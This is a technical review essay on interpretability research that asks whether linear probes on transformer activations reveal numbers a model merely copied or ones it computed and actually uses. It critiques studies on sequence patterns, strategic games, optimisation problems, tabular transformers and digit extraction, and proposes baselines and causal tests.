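Some prompts contain dozens of numbers in a fixed arrangement, such as a series of measurements or the payoffs of a game. A model may copy these numbers from one token to another, and may also calculate new ones from them, such as a difference or an average. Copying and calculation are hard to tell apart with a linear probe, because the probe can itself add and subtract the copied numbers.

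Suppose the activation at the end of "price 482, quantity 37" holds the price $p$ along one direction and the quantity $q$ along another, so that $h = p\,v_1 + q\,v_2$. A probe with $w \cdot v_1 = 1$ and $w \cdot v_2 = -1$ returns $p - q$, even if the model never subtracted them. The same goes for any other weighted sum of copied inputs. But no linear probe can compute the product $pq$ from these two copies, so a linear probe that predicts a product, a ratio or the outcome of a comparison is better evidence that the model calculated something.

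### Differences in a sequence of numbers

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, tested whether the model could continue a hidden pattern. They gave it 29 numbers separated by commas. The first 16 move up or down in random steps of 1 to 9, and no step occurs twice. Then the sequence jumps to a new starting point and repeats the same steps. In their example, the next number should be 442:

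| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 403 | 405 | 400 | … | 411 | 417 | 409 |
| Second pass | 436 | 438 | 433 | … | 444 | 450 | ? |
| Step from the number before | | +2 | −5 | … | +7 | +6 | −8 |

On 10,000 such sequences, the model's predictions had an R-squared of 0.9958 and a mean error of 4.27. Chowdhury and colleagues take this as a sign of strong pattern recognition. But a model that just repeated the last number would be off by about 5 on average, the average step size. If the answers were spread evenly from 0 to 999, repeating the last number would give an R-squared of 0.9996, higher than Llama's. Llama may still have continued many sequences exactly and missed a few by a wide margin, which these averages would not show. For their interventions, Chowdhury and colleagues used 100 sequences that the model continued exactly.

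They fitted one linear probe to predict the step of −8 from the activation at 409, and another to predict the final number, 450, from the activation at 450. They describe the R-squared of both as approaching 1. The step became readable after layer 7, where its R-squared rose above 0.8 and then stayed fairly stable through the first 16 layers. The R-squared for the final number declined gradually after layer 8. As with word identity, this may mean only that the number became harder to read.

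The probes probably scored lower than they could have because they were fitted by ordinary least squares, without a ridge penalty, on 4,500 sequences for 4,096 weights. If the activations were normally distributed, such a fit would have about eleven times the squared error of the best linear probe. A score of 0.8 for the step would then correspond to about 0.98 for the best probe.

The same problem weakens the control. Chowdhury and colleagues tried to predict the step from the activation at 450 instead of 409, got a negative R-squared, and concluded that the model stores the step at a specific position. But this kind of fit gives a negative R-squared unless the best linear probe would score above about 0.91, so the activation at 450 could still contain a rough version of the step. A caption in the paper instead describes the controls as probes trained on shuffled labels, which would rule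 out much less.

The step is the difference between two visible numbers, so a linear probe could in principle calculate it from copies of 409 and 417, but the copies would have to be very precise. Steps have a standard deviation of about 5.6, so an R-squared of 0.8 leaves a typical error of 2.5. If the errors in the two copies were independent, each copy could be off by only about 1.8. Wallace and colleagues' linear probes typically missed numbers up to 999 by more than 20, although errors for neighbouring numbers might partly cancel. Copies on circles would not help either, because subtracting angles requires multiplying coordinates, which a linear probe cannot do. Llama therefore more likely calculates the step itself.

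### Moving a step into a flat sequence

Activation patching gave more direct evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the model on a flat sequence, in which every number was 100. They then replaced one token's activations, from a chosen layer through the last, with those from a normal run. They also copied the attention queries of the final comma from the normal run, because the model can't determine from a flat sequence which earlier number to look up. If the model adds a stored step to the last number, it should now predict 100 − 8 = 92.

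Patching the token that corresponds to 409 sharply raised the probability of this answer from layer 14 onward. The number 417 does not occur in the flat sequence, so the activation at 409 must contain either the step or both numbers needed to calculate it.

The result also counts against the idea that the model finds 442 by adding 33 to 409, which would work because the second pass is always a fixed amount above or below the first, here 33 above. In the flat run there is no shift of 33 to add, yet the model moved towards 92. Because Chowdhury and colleagues supplied the queries, the experiment shows what the model retrieves from 409 and how it uses that information, but not how it finds the right place.

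To study that, they patched the output of one attention head at a time and weighted each head's effect by where it was attending. The five most important tokens were the ones that the calculation needs:

- 450, the number to which the model must add the step;
- 444, which gives the latest step, +6;
- 417, where the same step occurred in the first pass;
- 409, where the next step is;
- 436, where the second pass begins.

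In a final experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the attention keys of 417 and 409, which determine how strongly other tokens attend to each number, but left the content in place. The probability of 456, the answer with the wrong step, rose and that of 442 fell, but 442 remained more likely. They infer that the model relies more on the steps themselves than on their positions. Keys contain information about both, so the swap cannot separate them cleanly.

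### A linear baseline for games

The sequence study never checked how well a linear model could do with the visible numbers alone. For a step, it would have been perfect, because subtraction is linear. This comparison is more useful when the target isn't a weighted sum of the inputs, as in Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*

Sobotka and colleagues' simplest setting is a repeated game between a model and one opponent. Each player chooses A or B, and the prompt lists the payoffs for all four combinations and the moves in every earlier round. The opponent has a hidden strategy, such as playing A 63% of the time. The researchers trained linear probes on activations from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, taken at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move.

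For Llama, they also trained a linear model on the payoffs, all earlier moves, the round number and any candidate descriptions of the opponent in the prompt. If this baseline matches the probe, the activations may contain only a copy of the inputs. If the probe does much better, the language model must have transformed the inputs in a way that a linear model cannot.

| Quantity | How to find it from the prompt | Linear baseline | Probe |
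|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy | count past moves | close to the probe | slightly better |
| Equilibrium strategies | divide differences between payoffs | chance | well above chance |
| Opponent's type | compare past moves with two candidates | chance | well above chance |

Sobotka and colleagues drew the opponent's probability of playing A uniformly from 0 to 1, so after $k$ plays of A in $n$ rounds, the best estimate of that probability is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is a linear function of the moves when all games have the same length, but their games lasted from 0 to 30 rounds, and a linear model cannot divide by a varying $n$. The probe's small advantage could come from the language model doing that division.

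An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. Let $a$ and $b$ be the model's payoffs for playing A against A and B, and $c$ and $d$ its payoffs for playing B against A and B. Sobotka and colleagues used zero-sum games for this test, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If neither player can do best with a fixed move, the opponent's equilibrium probability of playing A is

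$$q = \frac{d - b}{a - b - c + d}.$$

Raising $d$ raises $q$ in some of these games and lowers it in others, depending on whether matching or mismatching the opponent's move gives the higher payoff. These opposite effects cancel out over many random games, leaving no linear relationship between $d$ and $q$ for a linear model to use.

For the opponent's type, one version of the prompt gives two candidates, for example one who plays A with probability 0.28 and another with 0.63. If the opponent has played A in a share $f$ of the rounds, candidate 1 is the closer match when

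$$(p_2 - p_1)(p_1 + p_2 - 2f) > 0,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities. A high share of A points to candidate 2 here, but to candidate 1 if the prompt lists them the other way round. A linear model again stays at chance, which is 50%, while the probes on the two larger models were right more than 75% of the time.

Accuracy fell below 65% when each candidate had separate strategies for red and blue rounds. In the hardest version, the prompt gave each candidate's payoffs instead of a strategy, so the model had to work out two equilibria before comparing them with the moves. In Sobotka and colleagues' example, the payoffs 3.7, 9.1, 8.5 and 4.2 imply that one candidate plays A about 51% of the time, and 5.0, 8.8, 8.6 and 0.4 imply 70% for the other. On this version, some probes did little better than guessing. The accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers fell in much the same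 way, so a switch to a nonlinear encoding is unlikely to explain the drop.

### What the baseline leaves open

A linear probe cannot do the nonlinear part of these calculations, so the language model must have done it. But the model need not have calculated the equilibrium or the type as such. A network that combines its inputs in thousands of nonlinear ways will produce many products and comparisons, and a probe can combine these to predict the target. Wallace and colleagues' untrained network shows how much a probe can recover from random combinations, although their probe was itself a small neural network.

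Sobotka and colleagues also measured how easily a probe could learn the opponent's type from each layer, using a version of Voita and Titov's description-length method. They divided the number of bits needed to transmit the opponent's types directly by the number needed when the receiver also has the activations, so a ratio of 1 means that the activations don't help. The ratio stayed near 1 in early layers and peaked at 1.85 in Llama (layer 40), 1.82 in Qwen (layer 50) and 1.20 in gpt-oss (layer 20). This is consistent with the model calculating the type over many layers, but also with the inputs reaching the last token's activation only in later layers. Running the same probes on an untrained model, or probing for an irrelevant product of two payoffs, would show whether the type and the equilibrium are unusually easy to read.

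The last token receives copies of individual moves. In round 15, probes on Llama could recover the opponent's first and latest moves almost perfectly after about 20 passes through the training data. The probes took longer to learn moves from the middle rounds. If the activation contains all these moves, a linear probe can count them, so the success of the strategy probe does not show that the model keeps a running estimate of the opponent's strategy.

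This affects how to read the study's main claim, that models hold accurate beliefs but fail to use them. When Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best move from the strategy probe's estimate, it had a higher expected payoff than the model's own move in about 95% of games. In Llama, acting on the estimate would have gained 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the true strategy. But a program that counted the opponent's moves could also have improved on the model's play. The result shows that the model made poor use of information at the last token, but that information may have been only a record of the moves.

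Changing the activations along the strategy probe's direction shifted the model's play towards the intended strategy in around 70% of trials (chance is 50%). In a poker variant, the rate for gpt-oss was close to chance.

### Features of optimisation problems

Other prompts state some quantities directly, while the model must compute others from long lists. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) tested five Llama and gpt-oss models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on four classic problems: packing items into bins, colouring the nodes of a graph, scheduling jobs on machines, and filling a knapsack.

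One of their graph problems begins with "p edge 100 1902", which means 100 nodes and 1,902 connections, and then lists every connection on its own line. They sorted the quantities to be recovered by the effort involved:

- Directly readable: the numbers of nodes and connections, 100 and 1,902.
- Low effort: simple counts and the largest or smallest number in a list, such as the heaviest item in a knapsack problem.
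- High effort: averages, ratios and other derived quantities. The average node in the example has 38.04 connections, and the graph's density, the share of possible connections that exist, is 0.384.

Some quantities labeled high effort take less work than the label suggests. The average of 38.04 is $2 \times 1902 / 100$, so the model needs only the two numbers at the top and one division. Finding the node with the most connections is also labeled high effort, but it requires going through the whole list.

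Da Ros and colleagues asked the models for each quantity and counted answers within 1% of the true value. The models reliably gave numbers stated in the prompt but did much worse on the others. Larger models did clearly better on low-effort quantities but only slightly better on high-effort ones. For the high-effort quantities, the gpt-oss models often returned no value, in some settings almost always, whereas the Llama models usually gave a wrong number. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the 3-billion-parameter Llama model worse, helped the 8-billion one mainly where some calculation was needed, and helped the 70-billion one throughout.

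For the probes, they ran each problem through the model without a question and took the activations from the last layer. They reduced these to one vector per problem by averaging over all tokens, taking the largest value of each coordinate, or keeping only the last token. Then they compared three kinds of probe:

- ridge regression on up to 128 principal components;
- a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units;
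- boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, on the same components as the ridge regression.

In some settings, the probes' estimates were within 1% of the correct value more often than the models' answers were, particularly for quantities that need calculation. In other settings, the models' answers were as good or better. Da Ros and colleagues later describe the probes' error as consistently lower, which overstates their detailed results. They conclude that models can encode information about a quantity without being able to output it.

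The comparison is uneven because each probe trained on up to a few hundred problems of the same type, with the right answers, while the models answered each question without any examples. If a quantity varies little between problems, a probe can come within 1% by always predicting the average. It may also use clues unrelated to the calculation. In the natural-language version of a graph problem, every connection has its own sentence, so a probe could infer the number of connections from the prompt's length. Da Ros and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may exploit correlations among the problems. A baseline using only the prompt's length and the directly readable numbers, like the one Sobotka and colleagues built for games, would have measured how accurate predictions based on those correlations can be.

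Averaging over tokens makes it even harder to tell copied inputs from computed quantities. If the activation at each item's token linearly encodes that item's weight, the average activation encodes the average weight. A probe can then recover the average even if the model never computed it, because the researcher did so by averaging the activations.

They also used the activations to predict which of several algorithms would solve a problem best. The results differed between nonlinear probes. Boosted trees were 4.1 percentage points more accurate than always naming the most frequent winner, but a small neural network was 1.3 points less accurate. Logistic regression, a linear method, was 1.4 points more accurate. Predictions from activations were about as accurate as predictions from features designed by experts. But the best method was only about 4 points better than always giving the same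 answer, so this similarity is weak evidence that the activations describe a problem as fully as the designed features do.

### Copying in a transformer for tables

Pooling removes a number's position, which is the best clue that a model has copied it. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) kept the position when they studied TabPFN v2, a transformer that predicts missing entries in tables. TabPFN v2 is not a language model and has no tokenizer to split numbers into digits. It receives rows with known answers and one or more rows to complete, and turns every cell into a vector. Some of its attention works across the columns of a row and some across rows.

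Gupta and colleagues gave the model tables in which the answer was $z = a \cdot b + c$. In a row to be completed, the answer cell starts with a dummy value that doesn't depend on that row's $a$, $b$ or $c$. By layer 5, linear probes on that cell could predict all three inputs and the product $a \cdot b$ with a very high R-squared, so attention must have copied the inputs there. The scores stayed high until the last layer, where they dropped.

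The evidence that the model multiplied $a$ and $b$ is weaker, because a linear probe can approximate a product from copies. How well depends on the range of the inputs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and evenly distributed, a linear model that sees them directly would reach these scores:

| Range of the inputs | R-squared for $a \cdot b$ | R-squared for $a \cdot b + c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
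| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

When all inputs are positive, larger factors nearly always mean a larger product, and a weighted sum captures most of this relationship. When inputs can have either sign, raising $a$ raises the product for positive $b$ and lowers it for negative $b$, so the linear effects cancel. A high score for $a \cdot b$ on inputs of both signs would be good evidence of multiplication. On positive inputs, the probe would have to score well above 0.86 to provide such evidence.

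The same ambiguity affects a claim about when TabPFN computes its answer. Gupta and colleagues could read the final answer with a probe at layer 5. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer, gave the right answer only around layers 7 and 8. They suggest that TabPFN computes the answer early and then keeps processing it unnecessarily. But the inputs also become readable at the answer cell by layer 5, so the probe may be doing part of the calculation from these copies, and the model may still have to do that part in later layers.

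In another experiment, they tested whether a probe could recover numbers that appear nowhere in the table. They generated tables from $z = \alpha x + \beta y$ with different coefficients and tried to predict $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the activations. When they gave the model each table separately, the probe did badly even on its training data. They then joined all the tables into one and added a column with a unique code for each pair of coefficients. With the combined table, the probe succeeded and R-squared rose sharply at layer 6, even though they had left out the activation at the code itself.

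Gupta and colleagues suspect that the successful probe identified which table a row came from instead of decoding the coefficients. Attention can carry the code to the other cells, and the probe can then learn which coefficients go with it. A researcher could check this by giving each code a random pair of numbers as targets or by holding out entire pairs of coefficients. The failure on separate tables is also hard to interpret. The probe received the activations of a whole table at once, which normally have far more coordinates than there are tables, so an unrestricted linear probe could have fitted any targets on the training data. The probe's poor training score must therefore be partly due to how they trained it.

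### How to test for a copied number

These studies suggest a way to test whether a model has copied a number to a later token. For example, if a prompt ends with "price 482, quantity 37, total:", one could use a probe to predict the price from the activation at the final colon.

1. **Position.** The probe should succeed at the colon and fail at tokens before the price. TabPFN's answer cell is a good place for this check because it starts without any information about the row. In the sequence task, an earlier token is a poor control for the final number, since all the numbers in a sequence tend to be close together.
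2. **Unseen values.** The test prices should not occur in training, so that the probe cannot look them up, as it may have done with TabPFN's coefficients.
3. **A baseline from the rest of the text.** A linear model that sees the price itself would be perfect, so the useful baseline sees everything except the price. In the sequence task, someone who knows only that the previous number is 444 can estimate the final number, 450, with an R-squared of at least 0.99. A probe there has to recover the exact number to show that it reads 450 and not its neighbour.
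4. **Separation from calculated quantities.** If every prompt has a quantity of 37, the total is always 37 times the price, and a probe trained on the price can read the total instead. The quantities must vary independently of the prices. With 482 at quantities of 37 and 12, the totals are 17,834 and 5,784, and a probe that reads a copy of the price should return 482 both times.

To test whether the model calculates the total, the researcher would use the same prompts with a linear baseline that takes both the price and the quantity as inputs. Because the total is their product, this baseline can only approximate it. If a probe clearly beats the baseline on new combinations of price and quantity, the model has done at least some nonlinear processing of the two numbers. The probe could still be recovering the total from a mixture of unrelated products, and running the same probe on an untrained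 model would help rule that out.

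## Whether the model uses the number a probe can read

A probe tests only a model's activations. Even when it recovers a number from them, the model may not use that number, because use depends on what later layers do with the activations.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, describe a tiny network for which the conclusion is false. Its activation has two independent coordinates, $h = (x, z)$, and its output is the sign of

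$$0 \cdot x + 1 \cdot z.$$

A probe with weights 1 and 0 returns $x$ exactly, so its R-squared is 1, even on numbers outside its training data. But the model's output gives $x$ a weight of zero, so changing $x$ from 482 to 17 does not change that output. The same can happen in a language model, because its residual stream can contain information that no later layer uses.

To test whether a model uses the copy of a number that a probe reads, a researcher has to change that copy and leave the prompt alone. Changing the price in the prompt "price 482, quantity 37, total:" will change the answer of any model that can multiply, whichever copy of the price it relies on. Su and Zhang's definition, that a network uses a quantity if changing the quantity changes the output, is therefore too broad for numbers in a prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested such a copy by patching. A probe could decode the whole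 number at its last digit, but the model seemed to take only that digit from there.

### Information and exploitability

Philosophers separate the information in a state from a system's ability to exploit it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

- The state carries information about it.
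- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it lets the system behave reliably when circumstances vary a little.
- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printing works. A driver's route depends on the streets but not on the ink, so when used this way, the map represents only the streets.

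Yetman accepts a small linear probe's success as evidence for the first two conditions, and uses interventions to test the others. The argument is that if a simple probe can exploit the information, the more complex network can too, just as an adult can follow scavenger hunt clues that a child can follow. Su and Zhang's network is a counterexample. The simplest possible probe can exploit $x$, but the network cannot, because its behaviour cannot depend on $x$ with the weights it has. The probe shows only that a network with different weights in its later layers could exploit $x$. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several sciences, similarly argues that information in one brain area may not count as a representation unless connections make it available to other parts of the system.

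### A transformer that extracts one digit

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested the difference in small transformers that they trained on a single task. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the model has to write the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For 482 in base 16 at position 1, the quotient is 482/16 = 30.125, which rounds down to 30. Dividing 30 by 16 leaves a remainder of 14, which is the answer. Because the formula specifies the intermediate values in advance, Darade and Thorat could ask whether a probe can read each one and whether the model uses it.

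Three 10-layer networks were trained on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They answered 99.83% of the questions correctly on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data. The table shows where linear probes worked best and, for comparison, the scores of a linear model given only $N$, $B$ and $D$.

| Quantity | Best position and layer | Probe's R-squared | R-squared from $N$, $B$ and $D$ |
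|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | token for $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results suggest that the model follows the formula, computing the power, then the quotient, then the answer. But when Darade and Thorat probed the same networks before training, they could already read the intermediate values fairly well, in some cases almost as well as after training. The R-squared for the quotient is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the quotient is $N$ itself at position 0 and much smaller at higher positions. In base 10, a probe that returned $N$ for position 0 and a fixed average for every other position would score above 0.99 without doing any division.

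To find out what the model uses, Darade and Thorat first stopped the output positions from attending to the token for $D$. Doing this in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Accuracy was still 91% when they blocked layers 2 to 9, but it fell to 35% when they also blocked layer 1. Most of the information that the output positions use from the $D$ token therefore reaches them in the early layers. This alone does not rule out that the model uses the quotient, because probes could already read the quotient in the earliest layers.

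A patching experiment was more decisive. Darade and Thorat used a second prompt, the donor, that differed from the original in only one of the three inputs. At every layer, they replaced the $D$ token's attention keys and values with the donor's for the output positions only, and changed nothing else. If the output positions took the quotient from that token, a donor with a different $N$ should change the answer. The examples below use an original prompt with 482, base 16 and position 1, whose answer is 14.

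| Input changed | Example of a donor | Donor's answer | Kept the original answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 450, base 16, position 1 | 12 | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 482, base 20, position 1 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 482, base 16, position 0 | 2 | 0% | 99.84% |

Probes could read quantities at the $D$ token that depended on all three inputs, but only the digit position, $D$, had a causal effect through the route from that token to the output positions. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that would be enough for the task. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, the networks still answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output mostly by separate routes.

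The model may still compute the quotient at the output positions. Darade and Thorat studied what those positions receive from the $D$ token, but did not analyse the calculation that happens there.

The training method may explain why the networks did not use the quotient there. Darade and Thorat shuffled the order of $N$, $B$ and $D$ in the training prompts. When $D$ came before $N$ or $B$, its token could not contain the quotient, so a network that had to handle every order could not rely on finding it there. A network trained with $D$ always last might use it.

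Darade and Thorat suggest why the quotient is readable at the $D$ token. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the steps that combine the inputs at the output may also run at the $D$ token and leave an unused by-product. Language models also share weights across positions, so a number that a probe can read from their activations could be an unused by-product too.

### Probes that read a related quantity

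A probe may also succeed by reading something other than its target. In 23 × 17 = 391, multiplying the units digits gives 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer (1) and the carry (2). A probe for the last digit could therefore succeed even if the activation held only the product 21.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied this problem in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They listed 108 quantities involved in adding and multiplying numbers up to 99, such as digits, carries and partial products, and tested each at five layers in each model, for a total of 1,620 cases. They used the activation at the final equals sign and included only problems the model solved correctly.

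The researchers counted the quantity as decodable in 1,445 of the cases, or 89%. They averaged the activations for each value of the quantity and required at least one direction along which these averages differed more than when the values were shuffled. The 89% therefore means that most quantities leave some trace in the activations, but not that a probe could recover them accurately.

Each quantity has a subspace, the set of directions that separate its values. Kumar and colleagues measured the overlap of two subspaces $U$ and $V$ by the smallest principal angle between them, which is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other:

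$$\cos\theta_{\min} = \max_{u \in U,\ v \in V} u \cdot v, \qquad \|u\| = \|v\| = 1.$$

A floor and a wall meet at right angles, but the smallest principal angle between them is 0 because they share a line. Kumar and colleagues counted two quantities as overlapping if the smallest principal angle between their subspaces was more than 10° below the fifth percentile for random subspaces of the same dimensions. Between 78 and 91% of the pairs overlapped, depending on the model and the task.

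The threshold for overlap is easy to pass. The subspaces had a median of nine dimensions, and the smallest angle between two random nine-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space is about 85°. A pair can therefore count as overlapping when its closest directions are about 75° apart, where $u \cdot v$ is only 0.26. The high rate of overlap shows that the probes for most pairs of quantities are not independent, but many of the overlaps could be slight.

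Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the shape formed by a quantity's values, such as a helix, belongs to that quantity or comes from a related one. They removed the subspaces of the related quantities and compared how well the shape fitted before and after. In 81% of 1,330 tests, the evidence for the shape did not increase after the removal, and they counted the shape as inherited. Arithmetic partly explains this share. The product of the units digits determines the last digit of the full product, so removing the subspace for the former should remove the last digit's shape in any model.

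Removing a quantity's subspace from the activation lowered the models' accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. For the main quantities, the drop was at most two points at layer 4 in every model and task, and it was usually largest in the middle layers. If information is missing from the equals sign at layer 4, later layers can still retrieve it from the positions of the numbers, so the small drop there doesn't show that the model makes no use of the numbers at that depth.

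### High R-squared but poor retrieval

Text embedding models offer another way to compare what a probe can read with what is used, because search software uses their vectors in a fixed way. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* tested 13 models on questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", with two candidate answers that differ only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The software picks the answer whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the question's, meaning it points in a closer direction. Average accuracy was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Models built on large language models scored 56%, and older models built on BERT-style encoders scored 51%.

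The study also trained linear probes to predict the number in an answer from the answer's vector. It reports that the probes worked better on the encoder-based models, although these models were worse at retrieval. It concludes that probing does not reliably show how useful the vectors are.

The probe scores cannot support that comparison. They are adjusted R-squared values, which correct for the number of coordinates $p$ given $n$ cases:

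$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n - 1}{n - p - 1}.$$

A valid score cannot exceed 1, but all the reported scores lie between 1.01 and 4.98. Scores exceed 1 when there are more coordinates than cases, because the denominator becomes negative and worse predictions give higher scores. The study set aside 30% of the data for testing. If that was 300 answers, the scores convert to an average R-squared of about 0.3 for the encoder-based models and 0.8 for those built on language models. The models that were better at retrieval would then also have been easier to probe.

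Even with the corrected scores, a number that a probe can read is not always one that retrieval can use. A linear probe could estimate the numbers fairly well, with an R-squared of 0.8, but retrieval with the same vectors was right only 56% of the time. A probe can give a large weight to the few directions that carry the number, which cosine similarity cannot do. In one of the models, sentences about a shareholding had almost identical vectors when their numbers differed by 1. Keeping the number is also not enough for retrieval, because the vector for "over 15%" has to be closer to the vector for 20% than to the one for 5%.

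### Removing what the probe reads

Before researchers began to probe large language models for numbers, they had already questioned whether a network uses the information a probe can read from it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on tasks that either did or did not require a property such as verb tense. Probes detected the property about equally well in both cases.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this doubt into a test: remove the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. For a single probe direction $w$, the removal is

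$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

Removing the direction a probe reads makes that probe give the same output for every input. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal until linear probes failed. They applied the method to BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Removing the properties that were easy to probe did not necessarily do the most damage.

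For numbers, this test can miss information that the model uses. Suppose a model stores the value of 482 along a straight line and each of its digits on a circle. After the removal, no linear probe can estimate the value, but the model can still copy the number using the information on the circles, most of which remains. If the copying is unaffected, the experiment shows that the model did not need the linear value, but not that it ignored the number.

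Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single probe direction more closely. Their probe predicts whether a statement is true, from activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model from Google that they had told to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. With $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ for its direction, the probe's output is approximately

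$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

They ranked the features in two ways, by the size of $w \cdot d_i$ and by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in $f_i$. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
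|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting $f_i$ | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest $w \cdot d_i$ | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on the answer, by sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Features with the largest $w \cdot d_i$ shifted the probe's output three times as much as features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. So the model does not depend equally on everything the probe detects.

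However, the results support this probe more than the paper's title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affects the model's behaviour. Removing the features that contributed most to the probe's actual output changed almost as many. The ranking by $w \cdot d_i$ did badly largely because it doesn't account for whether a feature is active. Tiwari and colleagues make the same point, and limit their criticism to judging features by the probe's weights alone.

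### What a probe's score limits

Even when a probe doesn't show whether the model uses a number, its error can put a limit on how precisely later layers could read that number with a weighted sum. The best linear probe is the weighted sum of the activation with the smallest squared error. If it typically misses the price by 29, no attention head can get the price more precisely from a single weighted sum of the same activation on the same prompts. Nonlinear decoding, such as reading digit circles, could be more precise. A badly fitted probe doesn't establish the limit, because another weighted sum could have a smaller error.

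*Conditional probing* (2021) defines usable information relative to a chosen family of probes. A researcher can estimate what a later component could obtain by choosing probes that can do the same calculations as that component. The method also measures what an activation adds to a baseline. For example, a researcher could give one probe only the embedding and another both the embedding and the activation at layer 10, then compare them to see whether layer 10 makes the number easier to read.

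Probes also help researchers decide what to test. Darade and Thorat based their patching experiment on probe results, which had suggested that the $D$ token might pass on a quotient. They recommend following probes with causal tests rather than abandoning them.

### When an intervention misleads

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common intervention methods produce activations unlike any that the model produces by itself. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also switch on normally inactive parts of the network and cause behaviour that seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

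A small change to Su and Zhang's network shows how. Let the output be

$$z + \max(0,\ x - 2000).$$

For numbers from 0 to 999, the second term is always 0, so the network ignores $x$. If a researcher adds 5,000 to $x$, the output changes, and the network appears to use $x$. Strong interventions on real models, such as Levy and Geva's enlarged digit reversals and the vector that Zhu and colleagues added, could also make a model appear to use a number it normally ignores. Cacioli's small steps along a magnitude direction are less likely to do this.

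Copying a value from another run keeps the intervention closer to normal. Let $\tilde{h}$ be the activation for the same prompt with a price of 450. Then

$$h' = h + \frac{w \cdot (\tilde{h} - h)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

changes the probe's reading from 482 to 450 and leaves every direction perpendicular to $w$ alone. With a quantity of 37, a model that takes the price from this direction should now answer 16,650 instead of 17,834. This is a much stricter test than asking whether the answer gets smaller. But even this activation may be one that never occurs normally, since the digit circles could still hold 482 while the straight line holds 450.

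If the answer stays the same after a researcher removes one copy of the number, the model may have used another copy. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time, where preventing only one would not have saved it. Yetman suggests rerunning the model and disabling one possible cause at a time. But if the answer stays the same after each removal, the two copies could be backups for each other, or the model could be using neither. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to remove both copies in the same run. For 482, that could mean changing both the straight line and the digit circles, at the number's own tokens and at every later position that holds a copy.

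An intervention can also change more than the researcher intended, because one activation carries many quantities. Yetman describes a check from earlier philosophical work by Harding, in which the researcher changes one property and then uses probes to confirm that the others are still readable. If a researcher changes the tens digit of 482, for example, probes for the hundreds and units digits should still return 4 and 2.
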